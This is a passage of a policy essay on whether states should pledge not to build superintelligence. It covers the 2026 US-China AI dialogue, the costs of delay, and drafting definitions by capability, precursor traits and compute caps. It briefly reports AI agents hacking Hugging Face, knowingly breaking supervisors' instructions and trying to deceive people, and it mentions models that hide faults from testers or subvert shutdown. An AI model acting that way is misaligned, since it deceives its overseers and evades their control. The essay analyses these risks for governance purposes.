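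The incident channel is the more practical result. Some observers compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but as Stan noted, the White House fact sheet did not define incidents in that way or any other.

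Suppose AI agents escaped from a laboratory in California and began breaking into computers at a Chinese hospital. With a working channel for reporting incidents, the United States could tell China that the attack was an accident, and the two could cooperate to stop it, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But China would not learn through the channel whether another Californian laboratory was close to building superintelligence, because a project that is going to plan produces no incident to report.

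Analysts disagree about whether the dialogue should aim for limits on AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to lead to agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat talks on reducing risk as arms control negotiations. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, also does not expect arms control but thinks the talks could produce a mechanism for managing crises.

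The objection has some merit, because if two governments must agree on limits first, they may end up without even an emergency channel. But a dialogue that excludes limits from the start cannot produce a mutual pledge. McGuire's approach could, although he has much milder constraints in mind than a promise not to build superintelligence.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) concluded that the summit had brought no major breakthrough. The two militaries also planned to sign a memorandum on preventing crises. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw these working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy. If he is right, officials might later use them to discuss restraint, but neither government has committed to that.

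### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to use the new dialogue to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times.

China's official account of the meeting is less specific (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump asked for more cooperation in areas such as farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xi's phrase is close to the principle in the September call and has the same weakness, since a government can endorse human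 control without giving up any project. At the leaders' summit that day, Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). There was a partial precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

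Bessent described the scope of the new understanding in more than one way. His phrase "any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of a single target. Later in the same interview he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, which could leave smaller strikes to a machine. He also did not specify what involvement means. It could range from an officer spending a day examining a plan to one approving a computer's list of targets in a few seconds.

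China's account of the meeting does not mention such an understanding. Official readouts often leave things out, so Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately. But without a Chinese text, Beijing could later say that Xi agreed to less, and outsiders would have no shared wording to hold either side to. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

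Even a precise and verified version would differ from a superintelligence pledge, because it governs what armed forces may let AI do. Both countries could build superintelligence, use it to plan every operation, and still keep the promise by having a general give the final order. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips also remained unresolved.

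It is unclear whether the two governments held the exchange they had promised for November. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention a session of the dialogue, and Bessent's reported remarks afterwards include no results from one. Neither source shows whether the incident channel has opened. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expected decisions on tariff cuts and the two countries' trade truce.

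### How far the texts are from a pledge

The table applies four of the opening section's six questions to the main texts of autumn 2026.

| Question | September call | Paris declaration | Washington summit | Shenzhen, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the state give up? | Nothing | No AI project, unless a national standard forbids it | Nothing | Major military operations without a human involved |
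| Who judges? | Nobody yet, but perhaps a future UN institution | National authorities, with independent evaluators | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Whom does it bind at home? | Nobody; it asks companies to test their models | Companies that signed, by their own promise | The two governments | The armed forces |
| How would a breach show? | Shared incident reports, if governments introduce them | Published test results, except sensitive ones | Alerts about incidents, which nobody has defined | No method given |

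The other two questions, when the restraint ends and why rivals should believe it, hardly apply to the first three texts because those texts contain no restraint. For the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent gave no end date and no reason for confidence beyond the two leaders' word.

The bill from Sanders and Casar and the ban that Sobel proposed go much further than any of these texts, but neither the American nor the British government has adopted them. Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, as Stanciuc reported. His government has refused a ban at home, which suggests that he wants something milder than a prohibition.

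## Deciding whether a pledge is worth making

A government considering the pledge that Burnham's government refused to make has to weigh the time it might gain against what people would lose by waiting. Whether the pledge is worth making depends heavily on what other states do and on whether superintelligence is close enough for the pledge to matter.

Kokotajlo said in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that his median estimate is for AI to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found a scenario with superintelligence in 2040 so implausible that he hardly knew where to start. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lee in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) and accepts that anyone who shares Lee's view should oppose giving up much for a delay. For a government that agrees with Lee, the promise itself is a small burden, and most of the burden comes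 from restricting related research and supervising the companies that do it.

### What a state could gain

The main benefit of a pledge is time for safety research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) starts from the premise that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. He says that when opponents admit survival might sometimes require a slowdown but reject one anyway, their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the cases where a slowdown is required.

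Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he thinks a few months would not be enough. A misaligned AI may hide its faults from testers, and developers may have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Safety measures may also slow the work.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, proposes a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Developers would continue until AI matched the best human experts, in the mid-2030s, and then pause. They would keep these systems in guarded data centres and have them work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The pause could continue if the problem remained unsolved. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo and his co-authors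 put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

A pledge might also influence other governments. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Carlsmith argues that a state may prefer to hold back once it expects its rival to do the same, and that treating the rival's refusal as certain can cause that refusal. A public promise gives other states a norm they can adopt, and it might reassure a rival that believes it.

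A government may also want to settle its position before a rival's progress puts it under pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials who fear falling behind could accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. It contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. A cabinet can probably agree on a limit like Compton's more easily before it hears that a rival is about to succeed.

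Dean Ball doubts the value of acting so early. He told Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", with the public moving first. Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer quoted by Mowshowitz, asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about how to make Anthropic's powerful later model, Mythos, safe. He thinks safety has improved alongside capability because customers want AI they can control.

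Tabarrok has a point about 2023, since researchers can't examine a system that doesn't exist. His objection is weaker against a superintelligence pledge, which would let developers build and study more capable systems until they came close to superintelligence. It also doesn't address the hidden faults Kokotajlo raises, which customers wouldn't notice.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a compromise in which both camps would agree now on triggers, perhaps unemployment above 25% or an extreme pandemic, that would make them more open to a slowdown later. Mowshowitz liked the idea but asked who would make such an agreement and honour it, given how often people have rushed past supposed red lines.

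### What waiting would cost

A safe superintelligence might prevent many deaths from disease and ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people alive today, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of his model, the best course is to reach artificial general intelligence quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

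Carlsmith offers a simple version of the calculation. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would end those deaths, a year's delay exposes the average person to a 0.75% chance of dying. The delay is worth it, roughly, if a year of safety research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. A fall from 10% to 9% would be enough. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which puts the yearly risk of death at 2.5%. At that rate, the same one-point fall would not justify a year's delay.

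The calculation changes again if future generations count, as Carlsmith thinks they should. The main drawback of delay is then the chance that an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or some other disaster ends civilisation first. He puts that chance at about 0.1% a year, so safety research would have to achieve much less to justify waiting. He concludes that a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile if everyone took part and there were no other side effects. His conclusion depends on how much a year of research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured.

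In both versions, how fast the danger falls matters more than how high it starts. Even a 99% chance of catastrophe is no reason to wait if researchers would learn nothing by waiting. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates who would keep a halt in place until safety is formally proven or there is an extremely thorough consensus. A government that copied the 2025 Statement's demand for "broad scientific consensus" might be open to the same criticism, depending on how many dissenters it would tolerate.

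In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls arguments for rushing to build superintelligence abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so his interests count in Bostrom's model, and he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

A superintelligence pledge would not delay every benefit of AI. *AI 2040* forecasts that the world economy would grow by about 85% a year by 2032–33 even under its slowdown, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) mentions cancer cures in 2035. These forecasts assume that AI can replace most human labour within a decade. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the plan, thinks the forecasts are too optimistic.

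Ball fears that a ban would forbid useful systems too. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate with Max Tegmark, he predicted that by about 2030 an AI would have largely solved mathematics, would be better than anyone at legal reasoning and coding, and would be speeding up AI research. He doesn't expect such a system to be dangerous. Tegmark answered that regulators could approve any system whose makers showed that its harms were small enough, as they do with medicines. If the makers of Ball's system couldn't show this, the country would lose its benefits for as long as the halt lasted.

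A halt might also give the lead to a less careful or more repressive state. Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit this. He worries that an authoritarian government could use AI to gain lasting military and economic dominance, and he doesn't think the danger of extinction makes that worry negligible. His employer, Anthropic (2026), wants democracies to secure a commanding lead by 2028.

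Hendrycks and his co-authors share much of the fear behind a pledge. They write that if people let AI take over AI research at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". But they reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt. Without verification, they say, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They prefer deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that endangers them. Their criticism applies even more strongly to a pledge that one country makes alone, but it would be weaker against an agreement that inspectors could check. *AI 2040* says such checks are feasible.

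The enforcer of a halt could itself become too powerful. Ball fears a government monopoly most at the international level, where Carlsmith also sees the greatest danger. Carlsmith notes that within a country, an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft without building aircraft. Rival states have no neutral regulator. To approve the next step in AI development, international evaluators might need to see a country's most valuable methods, and an evaluator loyal to a rival could pass them on. Governments might avoid this by sharing everything in a joint project or by letting one dominant state enforce the rules, but either arrangement would concentrate power.

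The technology writer Ramez Naam called the controls in *AI 2040* "a recipe for authoritarianism". Kokotajlo answers such worries by saying that the present race could also leave a few chief executives, or one president, in command of armies of AIs. A national pledge alone creates no world authority, so the objection applies to the enforcement that supporters hope will follow.

The last drawback is that a pledge can make countries feel safer than they are. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite the treaty against such weapons, which had no effective means of verification. A halt that relies on counting chips could also weaken unnoticed as algorithms improve. He cites a 2024 estimate that these improvements halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of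 the leader's computing power could match a paused leader after a little over three halvings, or just over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half years.

According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* estimates that a hidden project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to produce an AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. Carlsmith instead calculates when such a project would catch up with a leader that had stopped. He also assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate, although he expects a pause to slow that improvement. Even so, a government that announced a halt and then stopped paying attention could be badly surprised by a hidden project within a few years.

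### Leader, follower and bystander

The leading country, currently the United States, would give up the most by pledging, because its companies would probably be the first to build superintelligence and stopping would let others catch up. But they would also be the first to risk losing control of it, so an American pledge would remove the most immediate danger. Kokotajlo also sees a domestic benefit, because he thinks a superintelligence in the wrong hands could end American democracy, which American nuclear weapons never threatened to do.

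For a country close behind the leader, the value of a pledge depends on whether the leader makes one too. If China stopped alone, American companies would carry on and the world would gain almost no time. If both countries stopped, China would be spared a race it is losing. *AI 2040* gives this as one reason Beijing might accept a deal. Critics whom Mowshowitz quotes reply that China would never agree to stay behind, while America would insist on staying ahead.

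Their objection is strongest against an agreement that holds every country at its current level. A superintelligence pledge sets the same limit for everyone and lets the country that is behind keep advancing until it reaches that limit. That makes it more attractive to Beijing and less attractive to Washington. China may also give up less of what its leaders want. In testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence but wanted to spread AI through industry and public services. He put China's best models several months or more behind America's.

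A bystander, meaning a state with no frontier developer, gives up little for now by making the pledge. Estmark would mainly lose the chance to attract companies and researchers fleeing stricter rules elsewhere. Giving up that chance would still have some value for the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team warns that even a few experts who moved to a state outside an agreement could greatly help its AI projects. A pledge backed by law would stop such experts from continuing the forbidden work in Estmark.

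If Estmark joined an international agreement, it would also have to help monitor other states, which is expensive for a small economy. The MIRI team would offer such countries technical assistance and access to members' computing clusters. In *AI 2040*, they receive data centres and a share of the new wealth, but hardly any voting power. A state that pledged alone would get none of this and would still be exposed to an accident in another country, so it would depend on the restraint of states it can barely influence.

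Some bystanders have more power than Estmark. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all leading AI processors, and South Korean companies dominate the supply of the fast memory those processors need. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could slow every frontier developer by restricting exports. This would go beyond promising their own restraint, and they would have to accept lost trade and pressure from larger powers.

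### A leader that halts alone

Suppose the leading country is 24 months away from building superintelligence and its nearest rival is eight months behind. If the leader halts today and the rival continues at the leader's old pace, the rival builds superintelligence in 32 months, so the halt delays it by only eight months. The MIRI team considers a lone halt by the leader "most likely insufficient" for this reason. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. All the numbers in this example and the table are invented.

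| What happens after the leader halts | Months until superintelligence | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| The rival continues at the leader's old pace | 32 | 8 |
| The rival copies the leader's methods and catches up in three months | 27 | 3 |
| The rival catches up in eight months, then works at three-quarters of the leader's pace | 40 | 16 |
| The rival halts too, and the next country is 20 months behind the leader | 44 | 20 |

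Copying is a realistic danger. Rivals might steal a company's methods, hire its researchers, or train their own models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has urged US policymakers to disrupt Chinese use of distillation.

But copying could also make the gain larger. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Once the rival in the example caught up, it would have no leader to copy and would have to make advances on its own. In the table, slowing the rival by a quarter is enough to double the gain. So the world's gain is limited to eight months only if the rival keeps up its pace with no one to copy.

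If the two leading countries both pledge to halt, how long the delay lasts depends on how close the next country is to building superintelligence. A joint pledge could delay it much longer than either country could alone.

The months gained help only if someone uses them well. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sketches a plan in which a company uses a lead of two to nine months for intensive safety work. It contrasts this with one to three years if the US government secures the time, and ten years under strong international cooperation. The lead in the example falls within the range of the company plan but is far short of the decade that Kokotajlo wants.

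The leader must also decide what to do when its rival catches up. Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" to mean slowing down only as long as a developer can without falling behind. If the leader stays halted after its rival catches up, the rival builds superintelligence instead. In one of his illustrations, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. With those figures, the extra eight months would have to cut the risk from the rival's system by ten percentage points to offset the added risk of letting the rival build it first.

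The leader could avoid that by resuming work in the eighth month, but it would be breaking its pledge if nobody had yet shown that people could control the result.

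## Defining what the state promises not to build

A leading state that resumes work when its rival catches up breaks its pledge only if the pledge forbids that work. Drafters can define what is forbidden in three ways. They can describe the finished system, such as AI that outperforms all humans. They can list precursors, meaning traits a system might show before reaching that point, such as the ability to do AI research or resist shutdown. Or they can limit an input, usually the amount of computation used to train a model.

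### Describing the finished system

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence similarly describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Statement's wording suits a pledge better, because Bostrom's "any intellect" could include an enhanced human brain and his "humans" could mean average people. To outperform "all humans", a system has to beat the best specialists.

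Lawyers could dispute both definitions. There is no agreed list of cognitive tasks to test a system against. Even if evaluators drew up a list of 1,000 tasks and a system beat every human at 940 of them, its makers could argue that 94% is not "essentially all".

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the American bill from Sanders and Casar, sets a lower bar. In Stan's paraphrase, it defines artificial superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion covers a danger that Bostrom's definition leaves out. A system brilliant at hacking and biology but mediocre at law and music might be able to kill billions of people without being superintelligent in his sense.

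*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the bill's text, goes further still and covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. This wording would forbid artificial general intelligence, an earlier stage of AI, by calling it superintelligence. The summary also includes systems that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. This is a useful addition to any pledge, because otherwise a company could build a superintelligence, switch off a few of its abilities and say it had built something else.

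All these definitions describe a finished system. An inspector can confirm that a system outperforms all humans only once it exists, and by then it may be able to hide what it can do. Nobody can safely test whether it could overthrow humanity. A description of the finished system still belongs in a pledge, because it makes the purpose of the other rules clear and stays valid when training methods change, but a state that relied on it alone would probably discover a breach too late.

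### Listing the traits that come before it

Article I of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025 prohibits members from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, and from letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it, according to the institute's *Summary* of the draft. The drafters modelled this on the first article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

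In their agreement, Scher and colleagues set the limit before AI can automate AI research, because governments might have no time to react after that. They also argue that nobody knows how much training would make a system dangerous, so a rule that banned only superintelligence would rely on developers to stop at a point they can't identify.

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban any AI system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six. They include the capacity to automate AI research and development or to "greatly accelerate" it, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban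 proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. In their early summary, Sanders and Casar also named subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous capability.

Evaluators can look for these traits in systems much weaker than a superintelligence, so they could discover a breach while people can still act on it. This depends on good tests and on access to the models that companies use only internally. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute warns that if AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could advance faster than anyone can measure them.

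A list of prohibited capabilities can easily cover too much. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs, and a program that installs its own updates arguably modifies its own functions. A ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence is broader still, since almost any advance in AI could do so eventually. A government that signed such a list would have to decide which harmless systems to ignore, and a rival could accuse it of a breach at any time.

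The definition of recursive self-improvement can greatly change what a pledge forbids. Reason points out that the term appears only once in the bill, without a definition. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, so its effect would depend almost entirely on the definition. AISI distinguishes two things the term could mean. AI research automation is the growing practice, already under way at companies, of giving research work to AI systems. AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean full automation, with no human intervention needed. If a pledge forbade only full automation, a company could keep one employee to approve each new model and say that it had complied. A ban on every use of AI in AI research would stop a programmer at an AI company from asking a chatbot to find a bug.

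Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold between these extremes. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company considers progress "dramatically accelerated" when two conditions are met. Capabilities must be improving, or the company must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's work explains the speed-up, rather than, say, a larger supply of chips. A state could copy this threshold into a pledge, but it would need detailed access to a company's records to apply it, and it might not learn that the pace had doubled until months later.

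### Limiting computing power

A compute threshold avoids arguments about what intelligence is. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans those above 10^24. It also bans post-training, which is further training of an existing model (for example, by having it practise on programming problems), above 10^23 FLOP. This limit is lower presumably because post-training can make a model much more capable with relatively little computation.

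The Sanders-Casar bill also has a compute threshold, but uses it for a temporary pause rather than for its permanent ban on superintelligence. Stan reports that the sponsors define "advanced" AI as a system trained with 10^25 or more operations. Work on these systems would stop until a new federal department had written rules for them.

Scher and colleagues set their limit ten times lower because they think a threshold that is too high could be disastrous, while one that is too low would mainly mean losing useful technology. Many models from just behind the frontier were trained with only slightly more compute than this limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model, and OpenAI about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. They also expected training methods to improve before any agreement took effect.

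Before starting a training run, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will need, so a regulator could refuse permission at that stage for a run that would breach a compute threshold. That is impossible with a rule about what the finished model can do.

But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger. A large model that predicts how proteins fold could exceed the limit and still be unable to plan, so the MIRI draft lets its technical body authorise specialised runs for purposes such as medicine. It is worse for the limit to miss a dangerous model, which can happen because it doesn't count the computation a model uses after training. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, because AI systems can be copied and run in parallel. A company could automate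 research this way with a model that it trained within the limit.

### How a fixed cap loosens

A fixed cap also permits more capable AI over time as training methods improve. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI halves about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would halve 4.5 times in three years, making training about 23 times as efficient. A training run at a cap of 10^25 FLOP would then achieve what would have taken 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP when the cap was set.

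Progress may already be faster than this estimate. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its main finding, that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. The study measured capabilities rather than training efficiency, so it doesn't give a new halving time. The right-hand column of the table shows what would happen if the halving time had also fallen by half, to four months.

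| Years after the state fixes a cap of 10^25 FLOP | What a run at the cap is worth in today's FLOP, halving every eight months | The same, halving every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 8 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^27 |

To hold developers to what 10^25 FLOP can achieve today, the state would have to lower its cap to about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP after three years at the slower rate, or to about 2 × 10^22 at the faster one. As the cap fell, more people could afford to train a prohibited model, and the rule would begin to affect universities and small companies as well as a few very large ones.

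The MIRI draft lets its technical body update the thresholds so that its caps on computing power don't become obsolete. The head of that body can make an emergency change that lasts up to 30 days without approval from the governing council. The draft also restricts research that would undermine the caps, including methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to train systems approaching superintelligence. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would remain legal.

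Restricting research into better AI software may be essential. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether AI that improves AI software could start a runaway feedback loop. A cap on training runs would not directly stop such a loop, because each software improvement would allow the same chips to produce better models. Eth and Davidson also consider whether researchers need fast-growing computing power to discover better algorithms. If so, a cap would at least slow the research that makes the cap less effective.

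### When "Super Intelligence" means any AI

A pledge also has to name what it forbids. The obvious name is "superintelligence", but since September 2026 the US government has used that word for AI in general. President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported. He added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. A listener can't tell whether he meant ahead in chatbots or in building something smarter than humanity.

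Suppose the US government declared, "The United States will not build Super Intelligence until people can reliably control it." If "Super Intelligence" meant AI in general, the pledge would cover even a chatbot for the tax office. Opponents could attack it as a ban on all AI, and officials would have to ignore its literal meaning from the start.

The same sentence could also commit the country to nothing. An official could say that the country already has Super Intelligence and that the millions of people who use it every day control it well. On that reading, the United States had already met the condition for building more when it made the declaration.

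A joint text with China would also raise a translation problem. If the two governments worded the pledge as they worded their accounts of the Washington summit, with "Super Intelligence" in the American version and "AI" in the Chinese, the Chinese version would forbid AI in general. If China's translators used their own word for superintelligence, Beijing would be giving up a future technology, while American agencies could read the English version as covering every AI system in use. Each government could then accuse the other of breaking a promise that the other never intended to make.

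Drafters can avoid most of this by describing the system in the text and adding that the description applies whatever the system is called. The Sanders-Casar bill's term, "artificial superintelligence", is also harder to confuse with the new American name.

### Trying the definitions on the models of late 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 don't meet the October 2025 Statement's definition of superintelligence, a system that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. At Anthropic, AI systems did 26% of internal research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI. AISI found at the end of November that people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. If a model met the definition, its owners would presumably have given it those jobs too.

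The broader wordings give less certain results. Under the sponsors' early summary, a system needs only to match people across a broad range of tasks, and a court might well decide that the strongest models already do. Under the bill's text, as Stan paraphrases it, the answer would depend on which humans the court chose for comparison. A model could beat an average person in most domains and still lose to the best specialist in many of them.

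Several precursor traits are already present. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which closely matches the first trait on their list. The METR study supports this claim, although it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

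In the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents showed two more of the traits, hacking into computers and trying to deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part and that they acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Reason concludes, it seems correctly, that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier developers have already built. Supporters could answer that the list is working as intended, because the warning signs have appeared.

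Full recursive self-improvement, in AISI's sense, hasn't happened. A pledge that banned only this would not restrict today's companies yet, but it might soon. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts it less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit bottlenecks.

The compute thresholds would almost certainly apply to the strongest models. Developers often keep their training compute secret, but MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The leading models of late 2026 very likely used at least that much. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would also have stopped the training of DeepSeek-R1, which nobody considers superintelligent. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, because its caps apply to new training.

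Estmark could combine all three approaches in its pledge:

> "Superintelligence" means an AI system, or a group of AI systems working together, that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition applies whatever name a government gives to AI in general. To stay well short of superintelligence, Estmark will also not allow (a) any training run above 10^24 FLOP, or above a lower limit that the National AI Institute sets as training methods improve, or (b) any AI project in which AI systems have plausibly doubled the pace of research.

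Inspectors can check compliance with line (a) before a model exists. Line (b) applies when a company gets much more out of a permitted amount of computation. A company could still evade line (b) for a while by disputing how fast its research would have gone without AI.

Adopting both lines would disrupt little in Estmark, which has no frontier developer. It would disrupt much more in the United States, where line (a) would stop the leading companies from training new frontier models and line (b) would probably halt research already under way at Anthropic.

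## Choosing between conditional and unconditional wording

Estmark's definitions specify what it gives up, but not for how long. Its drafters could make the promise permanent, or let it end when people can reliably control superintelligence, on a certain date, or when a rival starts building it. This choice determines who has to convince others before anything changes, and what happens if nobody acts, which is likely when the question is hard and ministers are busy.

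### The forms a pledge can take

| Form | Who carries the burden of proof | What happens if nobody acts | How a government could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Anyone who wants to build superintelligence | The restraint continues | Withdraw the pledge openly |
| Until developers show control | The developers | The restraint continues | Accept weak evidence |
| Until a fixed date | Anyone who wants the restraint to last longer | The restraint ends on that date | Prepare quietly and wait |
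| Only while rivals do the same | Depends on the wording | The restraint continues, if it has begun | Accuse a rival of a breach |

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement is conditional, and it requires public support as well as reliable control. A pledge like this could last a long time. Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose might have to continue for decades.

Small changes in wording can reverse the burden of proof. If Estmark promises not to build superintelligence "until people can control it", a developer has to show that people can control the system before building it. If Estmark promises not to build "uncontrollable superintelligence", the developer can go ahead unless somebody shows that people couldn't control the system. Neither side can prove much about a system that doesn't exist yet, so whichever side carries the burden will probably lose.

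A fixed term, like the six months in the 2023 pause letter, is easy to adopt and forces a government to revisit the question. But when the term ends, supporters of restraint have to win an extension, perhaps against companies that have spent the whole time preparing.

The start date of a pledge also matters. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996), dated 29 July, announced a moratorium on nuclear testing from the next day. China had carried out a test on 29 July and, by its own account, already had a capable nuclear force. A state that set a later start date for its superintelligence pledge would encourage its laboratories to build superintelligence before that date.

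A reciprocity condition can work in two ways. Estmark could hold back now until a rival goes ahead, or it could begin holding back only once its rivals do. With the second version, every country may end up waiting for another to hold back first. Drafters also have to decide what must be proved. Rumours alone would not end a pledge that lasts "unless Estmark can show that a rival is building superintelligence". A pledge that lasts "only while rivals can show that they are not" might end at once, because it is very hard to prove that no secret project exists.

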